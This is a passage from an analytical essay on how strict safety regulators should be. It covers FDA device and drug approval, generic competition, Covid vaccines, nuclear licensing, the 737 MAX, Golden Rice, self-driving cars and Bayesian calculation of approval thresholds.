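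If this is right, safety should improve most at large companies, which have assets for the courts to seize, and Rogers found that it did. Among the largest third of listed companies, the chance of filing at least one patent that emphasised safety more than doubled, while smaller companies responded less and had smaller reductions in serious events. The devices that the FDA deregulated in 2015 had already lost their legal protection, which would explain why their safety did not change.

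Liability may therefore do part of the regulator's job, but it works least well on the companies that looser rules attract. When devices moved from Class III to Class II, the companies with the least experience of FDA delays increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. Small companies also increased their patenting the most. A small company can go bankrupt instead of paying damages. Rogers suggests requiring such companies to carry insurance, so that insurers have a reason to check their products.

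He also found that safety results were better for older types of device. He estimates that moving a type from Class III to Class II stops adding to the share of serious events once the type has been on the market for about 30 years. For a move to Class I, the figure is 63 years. More than 80% of Class III types are already past 30 years, but the FDA could not necessarily move them all safely, because the estimate comes from a small number of types that the agency chose and already thought suitable. Fiedler points out that these differ greatly from the devices still in Class III.

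### The cost of being first

A standard can also be costly because its requirements are unclear. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk device of a new kind spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in FDA review than those that followed it. That implies reviews of about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. The delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing the first device to market. Earlier studies of drugs, by contrast, had found that pioneers got through review faster than later entrants.

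Approval times depended little on how novel the technology was, but they fell once the FDA published objective guidelines on the evidence it wanted. Much of the delay therefore seems to come from working out what evidence an application needs, and a regulator can shorten that delay without accepting weaker evidence.

Small companies were less likely to be pioneers, which fits the idea that they find the wait harder to finance. Stern (2013), answering a question about an early version of the work, explained that the slower review also shortens the time a pioneer has the market to itself. An established company can gain by letting a rival go first.

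### Generic drugs after 2017

A generic copies a drug that the FDA has already judged effective and that patients have used for years, so requiring approval for generics protects patients from very little. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2022) used generics to study what barriers to entry cost when screening has little benefit.

Generic drugs faced high barriers. The 2021 working paper behind the article reports that a generic application took a median of 42 months in 2015, and that about a quarter of markets had only one approved generic. A single generic typically sold for 6% less than the brand, but when there were two, the discount was 48%. In 2017 Congress told the FDA to prioritize drugs with few makers, and a new commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, promised to promote competition. Approvals rose from 54 a month in the previous two years to 73 under Gottlieb, then fell to 61.

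Retail drug prices, adjusted for general inflation, rose by 3.7% in the two years before Gottlieb's term, fell by 1.5% during his two years, and fell by 5.1% in the next two. The timing is consistent with more competition, but other things also affect drug prices, so Mulligan used a model to estimate the gains. In the model, the first generic brings the largest gain from competition, but it does slightly more harm than good because approval costs use up most of that gain and the inventor's lost profit discourages new drugs. The second and third generics bring net gains. Overall, the extra generic entry from 2012 to 2020 was worth about 1% of a drug's sales before its patent expired, much less than the 8% that Peltzman estimated for the 1962 law. The loss of new drugs is the least certain part of Mulligan's estimate, because it was calculated by assuming that patents were already the ideal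 length.

### What the Covid vaccines show

Mulligan's other case is the Covid vaccines. Moderna made its first batch for human trials by 7 February 2020. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Officials and the industry had expected a wait of 12 to 18 months.

To value the time saved, Mulligan asked what another six months without a vaccine would have cost Americans. His simpler method counts only the deaths that the vaccine would have prevented if people behaved the same way with or without it:

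½ year × 500,000 deaths a year × 90% × $2.1 million = $0.47 trillion

The value per death is far below the usual figure of about $10 million because most victims were old or ill. They lost an average of about four years of healthy life, compared with the 19 years remaining for the general population. His other method adds the value of the work, schooling and ordinary life that people gave up to avoid infection, and gives $0.7 trillion to $2.1 trillion. That range assumes that a vaccine would raise private output by 3% to 10%, an effect he did not measure.

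Even the lower figure shows that delay in a pandemic is extremely expensive, but most of the time saved on the Covid vaccines did not come from the FDA lowering its standard. Companies started each stage of testing before they had full results from the previous one. The government's $20 billion programme, Operation Warp Speed, paid for factories and advance orders before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Covid was also so common that the trials quickly collected enough cases. Pfizer's trial enrolled about 44,000 people and Moderna's about 30,000, far more than most drug trials, and both vaccines prevented about 95% of cases of illness. The FDA did accept a shorter follow-up, a median of two months after the last dose, and gave Pfizer's vaccine full approval only in August 2021.

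The trials were worth running because a regulator that approved whatever looked promising in the summer of 2020 could not have told the successful vaccines from the failures. CureVac's vaccine used similar technology to the successful ones but was only about 48% effective in its large trial, and Merck dropped two candidates after early results. Mulligan's figures give more support to complaints about the final review, which took three weeks for Pfizer. At $0.47 trillion for six months, those three weeks cost about $54 billion.

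### What people use instead

Mulligan also argues that studies of the FDA leave out the untested alternatives people turn to while they wait for approval. During the pandemic, school districts closed classrooms, which clearly harmed children's learning and had little detectable effect on infections. About 20% of adults put off medical care for serious problems. The FDA did not make those decisions, and some would have been made even with a faster vaccine, so it is hard to say how much of the harm the wait caused.

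His opioid example has firmer evidence. In 2010 a harder-to-crush version of the painkiller OxyContin replaced the original. Several studies found that many users switched to heroin and later to illicit fentanyl, which killed more people than the change saved. The drug was already on sale rather than awaiting approval, but the mechanism would be the same.

The basic rule for approval counts refusal as zero. If refusal pushes people to something that does harm worth R, approval is better when

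(1 − p) × B − p × L > −R, or p < (B + R) / (B + L).

With a benefit of 100, a possible loss of 900 and no substitute, the highest acceptable probability of harm is 10%. If the substitute does harm worth 50, that limit rises to 15%. This adjustment matters most when the need is urgent and the available substitutes are dangerous.

### Whether harm shows up after sale

The evidence for a higher standard of proof comes from stents, and the evidence for a lower one comes from generics and old, familiar devices. Part of the difference is how quickly users can see that something is wrong. Someone whose contact lenses hurt knows it the same day, but a patient whose stent fails looks like any other patient with worsening heart disease, as the victims of flecainide did.

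But Rogers measured the age of devices, not how visible their harms were. Old devices may be safer to deregulate because engineers already know how they fail, even if a new kind of failure would be hard to spot. The same goes for generics. His results cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and both probably matter.

Fast results also make testing before sale easier. The Covid trials could be large and quick because infections happened within weeks. A harm that appears soon and often is easy to find in a trial, so there is less to gain by skipping one. Monitoring after sale has a clearer advantage when harms are rare but distinctive. In April 2021 American regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine after six cases of a rare type of blood clot among nearly seven million doses. No practical trial would have been large enough to find this harm, but doctors recognised that the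 clots were unusual and had somewhere to report them.

To detect whether a product causes extra cases of a common illness, such as heart attacks, someone has to record which product each patient received, follow their outcomes, and compare those outcomes with those of similar patients who received something else. European regulators lowered the standard of proof for stents without setting up such a system, so their doctors had to learn from American trials.

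## Approval in nuclear power, aviation, crops and self-driving cars

A bad stent harms the patient who has it, and a trial can measure how often it fails. A reactor or an airliner can kill hundreds of people at once, including some who never chose to use it. Such accidents are far too rare to show up in a trial, so regulators mostly have to judge calculations instead. In energy and transport, a refusal can also leave people using a dangerous alternative.

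### Licensing reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must license an American reactor before a company can build and run it. The applicant describes the design and the site, and calculates whether the plant would survive a list of assumed accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe. It also estimates how often the core might be damaged by combining the chances that each pump, valve and power supply will fail. The NRC's benchmark is less than one case of core damage per reactor in 10,000 years. If all of the country's roughly 95 reactors just met it, core damage would occur about once a century, so operating experience cannot confirm such a low rate in any useful time.

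The present US government thinks the NRC refuses and delays too much. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* counts 133 completed reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978. An accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), counts only two that companies have begun and brought into operation since 1978, and attributes this partly to an overly cautious culture at the agency.

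The NRC licensed 14 new reactors between 2012 and 2018, which suggests that refusals were not the main problem. Companies finished two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, for more than $30 billion. They abandoned two in South Carolina partway through construction and never started the other ten, mostly because gas was cheap and reactors were expensive. The agency's safety requirements may have raised the cost of reactors, which would be a deterrence loss, but a quicker decision would not have saved those projects.

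Losing or delaying a good reactor probably caused deaths, because power companies burned coal or gas instead. Our World in Data, a research group based in Oxford, estimates that accidents and air pollution cause about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 2.8 from gas and 0.03 from nuclear power, including Chernobyl and Fukushima. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, so it would prevent about 190 deaths a year if it replaced coal and 22 if it replaced gas. The coal figure comes from older European plants and is too high for modern ones with good filters, so the gas figure is the safer guide to how many deaths a year's delay causes in the United States today.

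*Executive Order 14300* (2025) gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. According to NRC (2026), by May 2026 the agency had issued its first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades and approved the restart of Palisades, a plant that was being decommissioned. It had also finished Part 53, a new licensing route for advanced reactors. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that Part 53 moves away from detailed design rules and instead requires applicants to make a case that the whole plant is safe and to keep their risk analysis up to date for as long as it runs. Nuclear Engineering International reports that officials hope this will cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of an application.

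In July the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most consequential in a generation. In October the agency decided to let applicants reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors. In November it set deadlines for hearings at which opponents can contest a licence, as the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains.

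Most of these changes affect the speed of a decision, but two others could affect its quality. The NRC's limits on radiation exposure assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose, and the agency is reconsidering that assumption. It also plans to narrow the work of its independent committee of safety advisers, which would no longer automatically review licence renewals. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the narrower role will take effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections.

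When Congress imposed deadlines on the FDA in 1992, it also provided money for more reviewers, but the NRC has to meet its deadlines with fewer reviewers. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell, who told Congress that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with interns and fellows. The administration's budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more jobs. The NRC says it still reviews every application independently and has not lowered its standards for applicants who reuse data. It will take a long time to check this against the accident record, because even if the NRC became much more careless, there would probably be no serious accident for years.

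### Japan after Fukushima

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 followed a wrong approval. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the site, but the sea wall was less than six metres high and the regulator let the reactors run. The wave flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. A commission set up by the Japanese parliament blamed collusion between the company, the government and the regulators.

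Japan then shut all its reactors, and none restarted under the new safety rules until August 2015. Utilities burned imported fossil fuel instead and raised their prices by different amounts in different regions. Neidell and his colleagues used those differences to estimate how much less electricity people bought as it became more expensive, and how many more died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which have 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

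In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi count 1,232 deaths from the evacuation after the Fukushima accident and a projected 130 from radiation, or 1,362 in all. They conclude that shutting down Japan's nuclear plants probably killed more people within four years than the accident did.

That conclusion depends on extending the city figures to the whole country, since 1,280 is slightly less than 1,362. Extending them is questionable because many homes outside the big cities are heated with kerosene, whose price did not depend on the reactors. People also used less electricity because the government urged them to. The economists Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka later linked those campaigns to extra deaths in hot weather, so price was not the only cause. But the estimate leaves out deaths from air pollution caused by burning extra coal, oil and gas.

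A bigger problem is the choice of what to compare, because shutting the other reactors could not undo the accident. The shutdown should be judged by the future accidents it prevented. To save more than 4,600 lives in four years, it would have had to prevent more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima. Japan had had one such accident in about 45 years of commercial nuclear power. This makes the shutdown look worse than the original comparison does, unless a much larger disaster was possible. While the accident was still unfolding, the head of Japan's atomic energy commission sketched a worst case in which people might have had to leave areas up to 250 kilometres away, including Tokyo.

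Deaths are also only part of the harm. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and the government has estimated the cost of compensation and clean-up at over 20 trillion yen. Shutting the most exposed plants for checks was easy to justify. Keeping every reactor closed for years probably caused more deaths than it prevented, though the number is uncertain.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an airliner by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer must show by analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets detailed safety rules. A failure that would destroy the plane must be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For a fleet of 5,000 planes that each fly 3,000 hours a year, that works out to about one such failure in 67 years. As with reactors, most of the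 evidence is calculation, and its value depends on whether the engineers have classified each failure correctly.

Boeing misjudged a risk on the 737 MAX, an updated version of a plane first certified in the 1960s. Larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that pushed the nose down if it seemed too high. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing did not class a false activation as catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Boeing later made the software much more powerful, and some of the FAA officials reviewing the plane did not know.

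The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered the plane's flight-control software.

Congress had allowed the FAA to delegate part of its certification work to manufacturers, so Boeing employees did much of the checking for the agency. The Democratic majority on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed the 737 MAX crashes on faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to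 737 MAX* (2020). Those disputes concerned other hazards, so they show Boeing's influence but don't explain the crashes. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, called the plane "compliant and not safe", Good Morning America reported.

The specific fault was that Boeing controlled what the FAA knew about the plane's most dangerous new feature. Delegation alone does not explain the failure, because the FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner and had relied on manufacturers' staff for decades while flying became much safer. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose such systems and gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

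The agency also missed a chance to limit the harm. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months.

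Strict approval of airliners does little harm because the alternative is safe. Airlines that could not fly the Boeing 737 MAX used older planes, which burn more fuel but rarely crash. For small private planes, strictness probably led to some deaths, though there is no good count. Until 2014 the FAA made it expensive to install a simple gauge that warns the pilot when the wing is about to stall, although loss of control is the main cause of fatal crashes in such planes.

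### Golden Rice

Regulators of genetically modified crops approve each "event", meaning one insertion of new genes into a plant's DNA. Developers typically test the new proteins for toxicity and allergic reactions, compare the crop's composition with that of ordinary varieties, and run field trials of its effects on other plants and insects. Large scientific reviews have found no evidence that approved crops have harmed people's health. The best-known lapse involved StarLink, a maize that American regulators approved only as animal feed because they could not rule out allergic reactions in people. Its discovery in taco shells in 2000 led to a large recall. Investigators found no proof that it made anyone ill, but traces of it kept appearing for years.

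Golden Rice contains added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries, and scientists had a prototype of the rice by 1999. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated what India lost by not having it between 2002 and 2012. They used the more pessimistic of two published scenarios, in which the rice saves about 204,000 years of healthy life a year, roughly 9% of the healthy life that India loses to the deficiency. Over ten years, that adds up to 2.04 million years of healthy life, or 1.42 million after discounting at 3% a year. About three-quarters of the benefit comes from preventing death and permanent blindness or eye damage, and the rest from preventing illness that children recover from.

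They then asked how much harm officials must have feared for waiting to make sense. They valued each year of healthy life at only $500, against the $100,000 that Philipson and his colleagues used for Americans. At that price, introducing the rice at once was worth $2.764 billion, minus whatever harm officials expected. Waiting would let them learn whether the fear was justified. The paper assumes that the answer arrives after ten years on average and that there is an even chance of the fear proving baseless, in which case India introduces the rice then. With a discount rate of 2.955%, the value of waiting is

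½ × $2.764 billion × 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.02955) ≈ $1.067 billion.

Waiting is therefore better only if the expected harm exceeds the difference, about $1.7 billion. The paper treats this as the size of the harm itself. But if there is only an even chance that the harm is real, it would have to be about $3.4 billion for the expected harm to reach $1.7 billion. Wesseler and Zilberman interpret the sum as a measure of the political power of the rice's opponents, but it would be the same whether officials feared protests or sincerely feared the crop.

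The weakest assumption is that farmers could have planted the rice in 2002. The International Rice Research Institute, which was breeding it for Asian farmers, reported in 2014 that its leading version yielded less than local varieties, and it had to switch to another version. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation had caused much of the delay. Each event (a particular insertion of the new genes) needed its own expensive approval, so breeders had to choose one early and cross it into local varieties instead of testing many in parallel. This is a reasonable explanation for the slow work, but it does not show that a good variety would have been ready by 2002. Each year that the assumed planting date moves later reduces the estimated loss by about 200,000 undiscounted life-years.

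The value of the rice is uncertain too. In a trial of about a million children in northern India, deaths were only about 4% lower among those given vitamin A capsules, a difference that could be due to chance, although earlier trials had found much larger effects. Critics also argue that capsules and better diets make the rice unnecessary. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that these had not ended vitamin A deficiency in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. The delay probably did cause a loss, but 1.42 million life-years is not a reliable estimate of it.

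The Philippines approved Golden Rice for cultivation in 2021, and farmers harvested some. An appeals court revoked the permit in 2024, citing the lack of scientific certainty about its safety. Drug companies do not have to prove safety with certainty, even to the FDA, which critics say demands too much proof.

### Self-driving cars

Federal regulators in the United States do not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards, and the government can order a recall afterwards. Some states require permits for self-driving cars. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and serving the public.

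In 2016 Mark Rosekind, the head of the federal road safety agency, argued against waiting for perfect self-driving cars when 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes how two researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, tried to estimate how many deaths waiting would cause. Their study, *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They varied how fast people adopted the cars and how fast the cars improved. Over 30 years, waiting saved no lives under any condition they tested, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Over 15 years, allowing the cars at 10% safer saved more lives under nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's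 *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

A 10% safety improvement alone cannot account for the largest estimates of lives saved. Even if self-driving cars had replaced every human driver at once, they would have saved about 3,500 lives a year, or 106,000 over 30 years. The rest of the estimated savings has to come from the cars improving faster because they are on the road. If companies can improve them just as quickly in simulation and supervised testing, most of the harm from waiting disappears.

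Regulators would have trouble getting proof of safety before self-driving cars are released. Another RAND study, from 2016, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without killing anyone to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have a (1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ chance of driving n miles without a death, which falls to 5% at about 275 million miles. No company could drive that far before launch, so regulators have had to rely on data about less serious crashes.

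The best data come from Waymo, Google's sister company. In 2025 its researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The company did the analysis itself, and its cars drove mostly in cities with mild weather. Human drivers would cause less than one death on average over that distance, so the figures are of little use for comparing deaths. Still, the choice of comparison is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference in serious injuries.

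Waymo's record supports RAND's point that delay can lead to deaths, but not the case for releasing cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers. Waymo made its cars much safer than that through supervised testing and a gradual launch, in states that mostly let the company decide the timing. If the same reduction applied to deaths, replacing 1% of the miles Americans drive with Waymo rides would save over 300 lives a year.

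Regulators also showed they could act quickly. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A software update can spread a fix or a fault to every car at once, and a Texas school district had recorded more violations after Waymo thought it had solved the problem.

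### Stopping the harm, and what people use meanwhile

These differences affect how strict a regulator should be.

| | Can regulators stop the harm once they see it? | Does experience elsewhere help? | What people use after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | They can shut other reactors, but not undo a meltdown | Partly, since each site has its own hazards | Often coal or gas |
| Airliners | Yes, by grounding the fleet | Yes, because the same plane flies everywhere | Older airliners, which are very safe |
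| Modified crops | Mostly, though traces can persist | Yes for food safety, less for local wildlife | Ordinary crops, and for some children too little vitamin A |
| Self-driving cars | Yes, through permits or new software | Partly, since roads and weather differ | Human drivers |

Strict approval is easiest to justify in aviation, because passengers still have safe planes to fly in when regulators refuse a new one. Aviation's record therefore gives only limited support to proposals to model AI regulation on it. There is a stronger case for approving self-driving cars earlier, because human driving is dangerous and any harm from the new cars can be stopped quickly. For the same reasons, it is reasonable to start with a small fleet, whose crashes would reveal a problem before it could kill many people.

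The power to stop harm helps only if a regulator uses it. After the first 737 MAX crash, which happened abroad, the FAA had the power to ground the plane and had estimated that more crashes would follow, but it waited. The harm from not having Golden Rice is harder to notice, because the children who go without it look like any others with a poor diet.

Reactors are the hardest case of the four. By the time a regulator sees a meltdown, it is too late to prevent the worst of it, which is a reason to require proof of safety before approval. But the coal and gas plants that run while regulators wait for that proof kill people every year in normal operation.

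## Calculating how strict drug approval should be

Comparing past decisions can show that a regulator was too strict or too lax, but rarely how strict it should have been. Some statisticians and economists have therefore tried to calculate the best standard. They assign values to the harm of approving a useless drug and the harm of refusing a good one, then look for the rule that minimizes the total.

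### What the usual threshold means

The two groups of patients in a drug trial will differ a little by chance even if the drug does nothing. Statisticians divide the difference between the groups by the size of a typical chance difference to get a score. Useless drugs score 0 on average. The FDA normally expects a score of at least 1.96, which a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of reaching. Statisticians call this threshold one-sided because it counts only lucky results in the drug's favour.

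Trial designers accept a higher risk of missing a drug that works than of concluding that an ineffective one works. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) quotes guidance that puts the conventional chance of missing a working drug at 10% to 20%, and calls this unequal treatment of the two errors illogical under decision theory.

The share of approved drugs that are useless can be well above the 2.5% threshold, because it also depends on how many candidates work. *Is control of type I error rate needed* (2023) gives an example with a 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a working drug. If one candidate in ten works, 80 good drugs and 45 useless ones pass out of every 1,000 candidates, so 36% of the drugs that pass are useless. At a 2.5% threshold, the share is still 22%.

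When the FDA expected two successful trials, a useless drug would pass both only about once in 1,600 attempts. With one trial, it would pass once in 40, unless the confirmatory evidence screens out useless drugs as well as a second trial would.

### Adding up the harm

The best-known calculation is in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019). It uses Bayesian decision analysis, which weights the costs of wrong approvals and wrong refusals by their probabilities. The underlying ideas are more than 60 years old, but drug developers hardly used them until recently, according to *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024).

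Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), a working paper, describes the costs of wrong decisions and of the trial itself. If the regulator approves a useless drug, everyone with the disease suffers the drug's side effects. If it refuses a drug that works, they all continue to suffer from the disease. During the trial, a useless drug harms the patients who take it, and each extra patient slightly delays a working drug for everyone else.

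The weights come from a 2010 study of the burden of disease in the United States, which rates the loss of health from 0 (none) to 1 (death). Montazerhodjat and Lo define a disease's severity as

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease).

This gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The same formula gives 0.07 for the harm done by medical treatment in general, and they use that figure as the harm of a useless drug, whatever the disease. They assume that half of all candidates work. They then compute the trial size and threshold that together minimise the expected harm.

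### One case by hand

A deadlier disease justifies a looser approval threshold. A simplified example, which fixes the size of the trial and ignores harm during it, makes the reason easier to see. Suppose a working drug scores 3 on average and a useless one scores 0, with the same random spread around each average. Approving a useless drug loses 7 units of health per 100 patients. Refusing a working one loses 70 units if the disease is deadly and 0.7 if it is mild.

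With the usual cutoff of 1.96, a useless drug passes 2.5% of the time and a working one fails 14.9% of the time. For the deadly disease, the expected harm per 100 patients is

½ × 0.025 × 7 + ½ × 0.149 × 70 = 0.09 + 5.22 ≈ 5.3.

Almost all of this harm comes from refusing good drugs. If the regulator lowers the cutoff to 0.73, many more useless drugs pass but hardly any good ones fail, and the harm falls to 1.2. The same change greatly increases the harm to patients with the mild disease.

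| Cutoff score | Useless drug passes | Working drug fails | Expected harm, deadly disease | Expected harm, mild disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 23.2% | 1.2% | 1.2 | 0.82 |
| 1.96 | 2.5% | 14.9% | 5.3 | 0.14 |
| 2.27 | 1.2% | 23.2% | 8.2 | 0.12 |

The regulator should lower the cutoff until the next drug it lets in does as much expected harm as good. If half of the candidates work, this happens at

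cutoff = d/2 − ln(C₂/C₁)/d,

where d is the average score of a working drug, C₂ is the cost of refusing it and C₁ is the cost of approving a useless one. For the deadly disease this is 1.5 − 2.30/3 = 0.73, and for the mild one it is 1.5 + 2.30/3 = 2.27. If the two mistakes were equally costly, the best cutoff would be halfway between the two averages, at 1.5.

A drug that only just passes at 0.73 has a 9% chance of working. Approving it still makes sense under the basic approval rule, because a patient with the deadly disease would gain ten times as much from a working drug as they would lose from a useless one.

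### The best threshold for each disease

The published article puts the best threshold for pancreatic cancer at 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the usual 2.5%. A draft of the article by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2017) gave 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than usual. The working paper covers 25 of the leading causes of death and gives 27.9% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% for prostate cancer.

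| Disease (2015 working paper) | Severity | Patients per group | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

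The best threshold was looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases. The best trial sizes gave a working drug more than a 98% chance of passing in all but one case, compared with the conventional 80% to 90%. For common, less severe diseases, the best design is a stricter threshold and a bigger trial. The usual 2.5% threshold with a 90% chance of detecting a working drug would be best only for a disease with a severity of about 0.02 and roughly 17,500 patients.

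The weights can also come from patients. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey that asked people with heart failure how much extra risk of death or complications they would accept for more years of life or better physical function. For a hypothetical device tested in 600 patients per group, the best threshold was 3.2%, which gave a working device an 83.2% chance of passing. The best threshold could be below 2.5% for riskier devices or more cautious patients.

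Device makers and the FDA paid for this study, several authors worked for them, and Lo has investments in biotechnology companies. Those companies would benefit from looser standards, but a threshold of 3.2% would help them very little.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The exact thresholds depend on some doubtful assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo count the whole burden of a disease as the harm of refusing a working drug, as if the drug would cure everyone. Few drugs for pancreatic cancer come close to doing so. In the example above, if the drug removed only a tenth of the deadly disease's burden, the two mistakes would be equally harmful, and the best threshold would be 6.7% instead of 23%.

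They probably exaggerate the harm from useless drugs too. A severity of 0.07 is slightly worse than the effect of flecainide and encainide in the CAST trial, where the extra deaths came to about 5% of patients in ten months. Most useless drugs are far less dangerous. The two exaggerations partly cancel out, so a looser threshold for deadlier diseases is still reasonable, but a figure like 27.9% is much too precise.

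The weights also go out of date. In August 2026 the FDA approved daraxonrasib, the first of a new class of targeted drugs for metastatic pancreatic cancer (Targeted Oncology, 2026). Refusing the next drug will harm patients less if their existing treatment has improved, so a threshold based on 2010 data is now probably too loose.

Nobody knows in advance what share of drug candidates work, and the best threshold depends heavily on that share. If 60% of pancreatic cancer candidates work instead of 50%, Montazerhodjat and Lo's best threshold rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, so a useless drug would be more likely to pass than to fail. Part of the rise occurs because the best trial size in their model also shrinks. With the trial size unchanged, the threshold would rise only to about a third. In the example above, if only one candidate in ten works, the best threshold for the deadly disease falls from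 23% to about 7%. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (2024) reports a similar swing, from 23% under one assumption about the sizes of treatment effects to about 5% under a more pessimistic one.

The model counts only the health of people with the disease. It would leave out thalidomide's worst victims, who were the children of people who took the drug. It also leaves out the harm to other patients when an insurer spends money on a useless drug, as Medicare would have if it had paid for aducanumab. Including such harms would make the best threshold stricter. Because the model multiplies an average harm by the number of patients, it does not suit a product that could do irreversible damage to people who never used it.

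The FDA already accepts a higher risk of failure in drugs for seriously ill patients who have run out of options, according to UCLA Anderson Review. A formula would make that practice more consistent and easier to challenge, but it would change fewer decisions than the gap between 2.5% and 27.9% suggests, because the FDA is already flexible.

### Whether looser rules bring better drugs or worse ones

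The calculation also assumes that companies will develop the same drugs whatever the standard. The economist Alex Tabarrok disputes this in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary for a libertarian foundation. He argues that strict standards require bigger and more expensive trials, so companies develop fewer drugs. A false refusal denies patients a good drug and also discourages research into the next one, while a false approval at least rewards research. Lo similarly said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Clinical trial study design* (2017) that looser thresholds for the most serious diseases would encourage companies to produce more innovative drugs.

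Tabarrok adds that doctors and researchers keep studying a drug after approval, so they correct false approvals, whereas false refusals are almost never corrected. This is only partly right, since the FDA took decades to remove ineffective pre-1962 drugs and nobody settled whether aducanumab worked. A company whose drug is refused can run another trial, although many will not think it worth the money. His point that patients differ is stronger. Someone with a severe case of a usually mild disease might sensibly accept a risk that the average patient would not, and a single threshold for each disease cannot allow for that.

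A looser standard also attracts worse drugs. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) assumes that a company will run a trial only if it expects to at least break even. If a trial costs C and an approved drug earns R, the company must think its chance of approval is at least C/R. A useless drug's chance of approval is the approval threshold, τ, so the share of approved drugs that are useless is at most τ ÷ (C/R). Setting the threshold at a quarter of C/R keeps that share to at most 25%. If the threshold is above C/R, companies can make money by testing drugs they know are useless, and nearly all approvals could be false.

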